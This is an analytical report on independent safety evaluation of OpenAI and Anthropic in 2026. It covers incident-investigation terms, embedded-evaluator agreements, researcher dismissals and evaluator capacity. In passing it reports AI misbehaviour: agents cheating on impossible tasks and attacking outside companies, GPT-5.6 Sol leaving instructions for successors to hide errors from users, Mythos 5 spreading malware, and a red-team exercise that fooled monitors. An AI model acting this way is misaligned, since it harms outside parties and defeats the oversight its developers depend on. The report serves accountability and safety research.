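METR published its proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely.

According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish first what had happened, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. Investigators would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would work. In the most thorough version, they would remove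 parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed.

| METR's proposal | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol | Not specified |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7–13 July | Yes, including some from outside the incident period |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers | Yes, and staff may share confidential information |
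| Search the training data | Outside the scope | Not specified |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable |

Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI agreement closely resembled questions in METR's proposal, but all six were about what had happened. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the behaviour. This was worth asking because many of the evaluation's tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. However, the answer can only explain why the behaviour appeared in this evaluation, not how training produced models that would go so far.

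The proposal gave less detail on how to share findings. The Decoder reports that narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, but mentions no rules on redaction or publication. OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms, and could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not describe, and they said that it had not.

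OpenAI gave several reasons for limiting the investigation. It cited intellectual property when it removed figures, withheld details of how it had trained the internal model, and limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a model that had just attacked another company was reasonable, but OpenAI could in principle have let investigators test it under strict isolation. None of these reasons obviously explains why OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were out of scope.

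Anthropic has not announced what it may redact from METR's incident report. It may again remove material that could speed up other developers, as it did from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An account of how training produced reckless behaviour could easily contain such material.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but any evaluator who needs the company's permission to return will feel the same pressure.

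### What an agreement already in force would have changed

At OpenAI, an agreement signed before July could have saved most of the nine days between tracing the attack and settling the terms. The investigators could have started with the message board, which OpenAI copied on the first of those days.

An agreement that also specified the data could have saved more time. OpenAI took 12 days to deliver the nearly complete transcripts after the outside investigators asked for broader data on 3 August. If OpenAI had known on 20 July what to collect, and had worked at the same pace, it would have finished around 1 August, two weeks earlier. This estimate is optimistic because OpenAI's staff were busy with their own investigation, and the outside investigators worked out some of what they needed by studying the first, incomplete data.

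Getting the data sooner might not have brought publication forward by the same amount. The investigators published when OpenAI released its own account, so OpenAI's schedule may have determined the date. In that case, the investigators would have had two more weeks for analysis, which would still have been useful because they had no time to read many of the results.

An agreement could also have given the investigators a right to the later visits. OpenAI had planned for only two days on site but chose to invite them back twice. Otherwise, they would have had to rely on transcripts covering less than a third of the relevant activity.

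A standby arrangement could have saved more time at the start at Anthropic, but this is less certain. The company announced the agreement with METR 41 days after its disclosure, but it spent part of that time finding and assembling transcripts, which it would have had to do anyway. METR may also have lacked the staff to start sooner, since two of its employees were working on the OpenAI report until late August. Terms signed in advance would have let METR begin with the three known incidents while Anthropic looked for others.

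Most of the time since then has gone into the investigation or preparing its results, and agreeing on terms earlier would not necessarily shorten either. The agreement could have required a short first report after a few weeks, covering basic facts such as which models were involved and what they did. The analysis of causes could have followed later. METR had suggested something close to this in July.

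A standby arrangement cannot take effect until someone notices an incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened in January.

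## From pledge to people on site at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies, this time without an incident to investigate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in an essay. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. He spoke of "employee-like access".

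Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days later, that six METR employees had access of this kind. OpenAI took 65 days, until 16 November, to sign agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside them).

### What the 33 and 65 days measure

Both figures end with an announcement, but the two announcements marked different stages. METR's staff already had their equipment and access by 15 October, according to CNA, so they waited at most 33 days. OpenAI announced signed agreements. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* points out that Apollo did not say when its people would start, so their wait was at least 65 days.

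METR also had a head start at Anthropic. On the day of the pledge, it was a month into its study of research speed-up, and Anthropic had announced their agreement on the summer's incidents three days earlier. Ten days after the pledge, METR published its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The 33 days were therefore the time it took to expand an existing working relationship, and a newcomer would probably need longer.

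Anthropic said in September that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. In mid-October, when METR's six people already had their desks, Anthropic described its other partnerships as still at an early stage. Faculty evidently needed more time than METR, though METR's greater familiarity may not be the only reason.

OpenAI was also already familiar with its evaluators. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack over the summer, and Apollo had studied how OpenAI's models behave when they know they are being tested. OpenAI also set out early what it wanted from evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas and seven principles that the company published on 22 September, ten days after the pledge. One principle was that companies should have time to fix problems before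 evaluators publish them.

Even so, the talks were slow. Zvi quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed around the beginning of October, as recalling that in his last week outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements to their access and scope. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. The signed agreements came about six weeks later, so negotiation probably lasted at least six of the nine weeks.

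### What the two sides argued about

The main dispute was over publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that on 5 October, 23 days after the pledges, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic announced METR's terms a week later. If this account is right, the disagreement over publication delayed the agreement more than security checks or equipment did.

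Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

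Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a company that can remove any confidential fact has considerable control over a report even if it never approves the text. OpenAI's distinction therefore matters less than it seems to. The useful limits on that control are a short list of what the company may remove and a right for the evaluator to object publicly.

The companies also worried about leaks to rivals, so the two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, as OpenAI had done during the summer's embedded exercise. Observers are quick to arrange, but an engineer is less likely to speak frankly about a safety problem with a company observer in the room.

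Another proposal would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such rule must apply to individual employees rather than whole organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which suggests the company still wants some such restriction.

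The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that knows the secrets of several AI companies is a more attractive target than one that only tests public models.

These arguments are hard to settle because evidence of danger can also be a trade secret. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Evaluators need the training data to find out whether the developer trained the model to pass that test, but companies are reluctant to share the data. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites this as a reason for giving evaluators the same access as employees.

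Evaluators tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on minimum conditions. In September they published an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR separately proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

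These conditions bind only companies that accept them. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that AI companies control the access evaluators depend on, which gives the companies leverage over what evaluators report. If an evaluator holds out for better terms, the company may choose another that doesn't.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, with more access and freedom to publish at the higher ones.

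| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators placed by mid-October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | What a narrow investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio and others |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly | None named |
| Top | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

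METR can examine Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices, but not customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News. This may be as useful as the formal access, because an outsider who can search internal information still has to know what to search for.

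The evidence that Anthropic removed from the heavily redacted November study of research speed-up doesn't obviously fall under customer data, legal advice or model architecture. But METR had started the study in August, so older and looser publication terms probably applied, and the redactions don't show how the new October terms work. A proper test would be a report on something embarrassing that METR begins under the October terms.

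Some security specialists doubt that six people can do the job. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that employee-level access brings "employee-level volume". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up, because it would have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing its own tests. Krell adds that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its case, since large banks get whole teams of them. He is right that METR will cover only part of the company, but broad access lets METR choose which part, so Anthropic can't be sure in advance what METR will miss.

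SecureBio has a much narrower task, which is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. In mid-October, two months after the August report, SecureBio was still working on its review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards. A trial period makes sense for a company that wants to see how an evaluator handles secrets. But it also means that SecureBio must criticise Anthropic in a document Anthropic can block, while hoping Anthropic will grant it those extra rights and access.

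Faculty's planned work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Its independence is open to question because its parent company, Accenture, has commercial ties to Anthropic, and a harsh report could lose Accenture business unrelated to the evaluation. METR and SecureBio also depend on Anthropic for access, but they are nonprofits.

Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. The conflict of interest remains, and Anthropic had not settled the terms for access and reporting when it announced Faculty's role. The conflict would be worse if Anthropic's right to approve reports from new firms also covers Faculty, because readers couldn't tell whether a favourable finding had been edited. Anthropic could reduce the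 problem by publishing the terms and the size of its business with Accenture, and by letting METR check a sample of Faculty's work.

Anthropic was also in talks in October with Hugging Face, which has recent experience of what AI agents can do to an outside company. CNA does not say what Hugging Face would evaluate.

### OpenAI's four agreements

The terms of the four agreements vary a lot.

| Evaluator | People and length | Subject | Access | Publication |
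|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models work covertly against OpenAI | Training data, code, logs and model versions for agreed models and periods; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can redact supporting evidence |
| METR | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | – |
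| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, safety documents, approved employees | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | – | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

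Apollo's project, the clearest example of how such an engagement works, concerns "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. OpenAI had already found something like this while training GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

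To test the claim about training, Apollo can examine reinforcement learning runs, in which a model tries many tasks and gets rewards for success. It can see the rewards and the model's available reasoning, and can question versions of the model saved partway through. If a model received high rewards after evading a safeguard, Apollo could look for the same behaviour in later versions, which would provide evidence that tests of a finished model can't.

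OpenAI can still withhold data if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates security risks or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to enforce, since unfavourable data can easily be commercially sensitive too. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) raises a related problem. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but other researchers may not be able to check them if OpenAI removes the evidence.

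Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved and can suggest people to add to the list. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for part of a training run. If Apollo has the logs for that period, it can check the claim and publish the finding. If the logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and may only be able to report that OpenAI declined. This rule keeps rumours out of the published findings, but OpenAI also learns from Apollo's request what its employees have said, and perhaps who said it.

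METR's agreement covers a narrower subject but gives METR more freedom within it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, it can also run the main model it is studying, or at least versions saved during that run.

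In October, however, METR had proposed a broad search for the worst things a developer's agents might plausibly do, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The two sides also have a preliminary agreement on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but had not settled its scope by 16 November, so METR's agreement was still partly unfinished after 65 days.

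Transluce will first spend six weeks examining the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stages of training, to judge their coverage and quality. The two sides have so far only stated an intention to continue early in 2027, when Transluce would see more models and learn how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model. This would be valuable because a good test does little for safety if a company releases the model whatever the result.

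Goodfire's work is the furthest from an audit. Its staff will use their tools to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help OpenAI correct them. This could make the models safer, but Zvi thinks it looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though its work is still mainly for OpenAI, whose models it examines.

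### The dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals matter for embedded evaluation because Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

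OpenAI rejects this account. It says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it dismissed no one for raising safety concerns. It also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company has not published evidence that would let outsiders decide who is right.

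On 8 October the three researchers sent OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and protect open discussion between its own safety staff and external ones. OpenAI said it agreed. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. It signed with METR in November, so the worst of what they feared did not happen.

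Their other concern is harder to dismiss. Wang wrote that the remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, employees who don't know those reasons can't tell which conversations are safe. An evaluator may then have every document it asked for but no one willing to explain which ones matter. OpenAI could help by giving staff written rules on what they may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

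### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

OpenAI calls the four agreements a first phase. It says evaluators get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as ITPro reports, and links the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

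Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have overlooked. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The employees most likely to point out what evaluators have missed may be the least willing to talk under that condition.

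Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluation teams, and that it offers each organisation different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but Apollo itself similarly says that a truly independent assessment requires employee-level access, including to records a developer might prefer to hide. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards that.

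The dismissed researchers go further. They regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise and think its terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Zvi also thinks the terms fall well short of the pledge, and notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's remit at Anthropic does include the company's practices. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, however, considers the projects reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as the start of something broader.

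The critics are right about the wording. Employees can usually ask any colleague a question and read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI's evaluators can do neither. The lack of industry standards may explain some differences in detail, but by 16 November OpenAI had already had a month to look at Anthropic's arrangement with METR. OpenAI has given capable evaluators access to valuable material and may still keep the promise later, but it had not done so when it announced these agreements.

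The narrower terms don't seem to have saved time either. When a contract grants access only to particular models, periods, documents and people, the two sides have to negotiate each of them, whereas with employee-level access they can start from nearly everything and negotiate a few exceptions. METR's long history with Anthropic also helped, so one comparison can't show how much the access terms mattered. Still, it gives companies a reason not to assume that a limited pilot is the quickest way to begin.

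METR had published nothing from the new agreement with OpenAI by 23 November, which is unsurprising only a week after the signing. Even if everyone had started on 16 November, Transluce's first six weeks would end on 28 December, and Apollo's four months would end in mid-March 2027, just over six months after Altman's pledge. Writing and redaction could add more time.

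## The small number of people who do this work

METR must now staff agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. In late November 2026, METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website, in addition to leadership and policy staff. If the six people at Anthropic are all technical staff, they make up almost a quarter of that group.

### Staff and money

METR has grown slowly for an organisation in such demand. In March 2024 it had 20 employees, and TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described it as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. By the summer of 2026 it had around 35, according to Business Standard, which cites Business Insider. In October, CNBC (2026) reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

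METR's funding has grown much faster. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, nearly five times that total. That would be enough to employ 141 people for a year at METR's highest advertised salary of $503,000, although the commitments may cover several years and METR has other costs. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money.

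Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money, because evaluators need a viable business model and someone to pay them. He and Barnes may both be right, about different organisations. METR has many donors and can afford to refuse money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees, though it does accept free use of the companies' models. A new evaluator without METR's reputation would find it much harder to refuse that money.

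Investors will fund some kinds of evaluation. Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its benchmarks measure how well models do industry-specific tasks, which is useful to anyone choosing a model. It is less clear who would invest in a company that investigates why a client's AI agents attacked someone else.

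### How much of the work METR does

METR published about 15 assessments of the four large developers between August 2025 and November 2026, roughly one a month. The table leaves out routine measurements of what released models can do.

| Company assessed | Reviews of the company's own risk analysis | Pre-release evaluations | Studies and investigations with internal access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
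| Anthropic | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These figures don't show METR's share of all outside testing. Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and government institutes also test models before release, and calculating METR's share would require counting all of their work. METR's share of short pre-release tests may well be modest.

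METR took part in several of the deeper projects: the Hugging Face investigation, both three-week embedded exercises, the Frontier Risk Report and the study of research speed-up at Anthropic. It also has the agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and in mid-October it was the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier of access. Redwood Research also worked on two of these projects, but by late November METR listed Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, among its own technical staff.

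The table also shows that 14 of METR's 15 assessments looked at Anthropic or OpenAI alone. Only the Frontier Risk Report covered Google or Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI have been more willing to invite METR in, so the companies readers know most about are not necessarily the ones that most need checking.

Some of these projects depended on one or two people. In the embedded exercise at Anthropic, a single METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This was a valuable result for three weeks of one person's time, but a different attacker might have found other weaknesses, and nobody else had the access to try. METR's October review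 of Anthropic's August risk report lists Barnes herself as one of its three authors, which suggests METR has few people to spare for such work.

The companies can also depend on a small number of people. When OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR lost its main technical contact from the Hugging Face investigation.

### Why new money is slow to produce auditors

An auditor of a frontier developer has to understand how the company trains its models, design experiments, read long records of what AI agents did, and notice when an employee's answer is incomplete. People mostly learn these skills at the developers or in a few research groups. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Tom Cunningham, an economist who joined in autumn 2025, had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI. METR has also recruited from top PhD programmes and given permanent jobs to some of its contractors.

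AI developers want to hire the same people. METR's top advertised salary gives some idea of what it takes to compete with them, but a nonprofit can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing AI company may be worth more than the salary. In a June progress report for donors, METR said it had strong interest from candidates, which seems to contradict Barnes. METR probably emphasized good news for that audience, but both accounts could be true if many people apply and few can do the work.

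New staff also need time to learn METR's methods. The people who can teach them are the ones who carry out the assessments, so fast hiring may slow the work at first. Developers then have to screen anyone who will see their secrets. Each additional person with access is another possible source of leaks, so a developer has reason to prefer a small team it already knows, even when a larger one would find more problems.

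Conflict-of-interest rules narrow the choice further. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and audit roles. This is sensible, because an auditor may go easy on former colleagues or on a company they hope to join. But a one-year rule would have kept Cunningham away from OpenAI for his first year at METR, when his knowledge of the company was freshest. If developers also barred individuals from working inside two companies at once, METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, and couldn't move its most experienced people to whichever company had just had an incident.

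### Access or capacity

People in the field have disagreed for years about whether audits are scarce because evaluators lack staff or because companies don't give them access. In 2024 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he knew of no third party able to do a strong audit of the company. He doubted that such an audit was a real option, and noted that Anthropic had promised to consult outside experts and fund new evaluators.

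METR had given his view some support. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its work on those models as informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements, in which it had no right or responsibility to disclose what it found.

A member of METR's staff replied to Hatfield-Dodds that METR was somewhat short of capacity and couldn't promise thorough evaluations for all the leading companies at short notice. But the staff member said the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck, especially for work that took little labour, such as commenting on a company's safety policy or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe its processes.

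Events over the next two years largely confirmed this. METR's staff nearly doubled between March 2024 and the summer of 2026, but what it could see and say changed far more. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) was even able to judge Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. The embedded exercise at Anthropic needed only one employee, much as the reply had predicted. Extra staff alone would not have let METR do any of this under the terms it had for GPT-4 and Claude.

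By 2026 Barnes was naming talent as the problem, and that summer's events give her some support. On 30 July Anthropic said it was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and could query the relevant models. The two didn't sign an agreement until September, and METR was also busy at OpenAI that summer. With more staff, METR might have started sooner, though the two sides may have needed the time to agree on terms.

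The investigation at OpenAI ran into both limits, because the data arrived late and three people were too few to read all the results. In the autumn, access became the main obstacle again, as evaluators and companies argued over who would control publication.

Barnes and the 2024 reply are therefore compatible. Access determines whether a project can happen, and staff numbers limit how many can happen at once. In 2024, few companies offered deep access, so METR's size mattered less. In 2026, two companies wanted METR inside at the same time, and any other company that grants deep access will compete for the same people. Standby arrangements face the same limit. If Anthropic and OpenAI both kept METR on call, two incidents in the same month, as in July 2026, could leave one company waiting.

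Hatfield-Dodds was also partly right. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that their lowest level of assurance was still the best that current practice achieved, so a full audit remained some way off. But outsiders have been useful without one. METR's checklist in the summer of 2025, which took a small team and some good questions, led Anthropic to correct its own report.

### One testing company's mistake at four developers

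Relying on a few evaluators also means one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers at once. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, made such a mistake in 2026. Its tests gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google access to the real internet, and some broke into real organisations' systems. These break-ins were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

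Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the test behind most of the disclosures. A model had to help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal data from a production database. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company and failed to notice that it matched a real website's domain. Internet access was on, so in a handful of runs the model attacked the real site, extracted credentials and got into its database.

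Irregular says such incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs in full would have had less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. Automated monitoring is difficult too, because the models are supposed to behave like attackers, so most of what they do looks suspicious. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models, which leaves little time to check each set-up by hand and may have made mistakes more likely.

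| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its transcripts and stops all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the incidents |
| By 5 August | OpenAI and Meta disclose theirs |
| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether other clients were affected |
| 31 August | Anthropic says external cyber evaluations have resumed |
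| 18 September | Google confirms that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic checked its transcripts. The earliest of the three incidents was in April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months. Having one supplier did help with the repair, because once one customer had found the problem, Irregular could disable the faulty test for all of them.

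It did not help the public learn quickly. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the relevant developers in late July. But when journalists asked in early August whether other clients had the same problem, Irregular said it could not go into further details, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Six weeks later, Google confirmed that it was one of the affected clients. Irregular says it waited to give its own account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. That is ordinary courtesy to clients, but it let the last client to comment decide when the public could learn the full extent of the problem.

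The companies also described the cause differently. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Irregular called it "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. OpenAI likewise described a misconfigured test and a fictional target whose name matched a real domain, in a post quoted in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026). Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. All three scenarios had open internet access, but they did not all involve a fictional company whose name matched a real domain.

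Outsiders can't settle the difference from what Irregular has published. One critic, Woodward, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because it lacks dates, names of the people responsible for the fixes, and criteria for checking them. The evaluator had no agreed auditor of its own.

Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment is mainly evidence of a problem in managing suppliers, whereas four companies each losing control of a model would be evidence of what the models can do. This fairly explains why the models had internet access, but it explains less about what they did with it, since Anthropic later concluded that its models had acted recklessly.

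The mistake also reduced outside testing. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and its internal ones only briefly. The external halt lasted at most 39 days, from 23 July to 31 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training. The halt applied to external cyber evaluations in general, so even an evaluator with a perfectly secure test environment would have had to wait. Stopping was sensible while nobody knew how far the problem went, but it left Anthropic's own staff as the main check on the hacking abilities of its unreleased models during those weeks.

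Anthropic introduced new rules for third-party testers when it resumed model testing, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. That is six times the number of technical staff METR listed in November. No independent evaluator can reassign this many people within weeks, as a large developer can.

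METR does different work from Irregular, but a serious failure at METR could spread in a similar way. If a thief stole one developer's secrets from METR, other developers might suspend METR's access too, and the reviews, embedded teams and incident investigations could all stop at once. An error in METR's methods would be harder to notice, because METR produces so much of the deeper outside evidence on these companies.

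### Ways to widen the pool

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities such as security. This would let a developer accept an unfamiliar evaluator without months of trial work. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in America. The new body could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work, and might have examined a case like Irregular's. The main objection, which Brundage and colleagues raise too, is that a certificate can turn audits into a checkbox exercise. The programme would also be hard to start, because the people best able to write the exams and judge the candidates are already too busy.

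They also suggest that evaluators form consortia or subcontract parts of an audit. A specialist in biology or computer security could then contribute without learning how to do the rest of the audit. Irregular's case is a reason for some caution, since two organisations can each assume that the other has checked something. Anthropic misunderstood how Irregular had set up the tests, so it told its models that they had no internet access. Irregular now plans to agree each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers in writing. It also wants a framework for sharing evidence, such as transcripts, to be in place before an incident happens.

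Large consulting firms could supply people faster than nonprofits can train them, which is part of the appeal of Faculty and its parent company, Accenture. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly because the work is urgent, but thinks long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Venkatasubramanian asks whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report will lose business. Pooled funding would ease that concern, though Accenture would still have other business with Anthropic.

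Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to test AI companies against safety criteria. Licences could create steady demand, which would encourage people to found new evaluators. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, expects an "influx of capital" into the field. He also worries that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue will start approving whatever they see, so he wants governments to oversee them. But licensing would create demand before there were enough skilled people to meet it, and if many companies needed a licensed auditor at once, some would get an inexperienced one.

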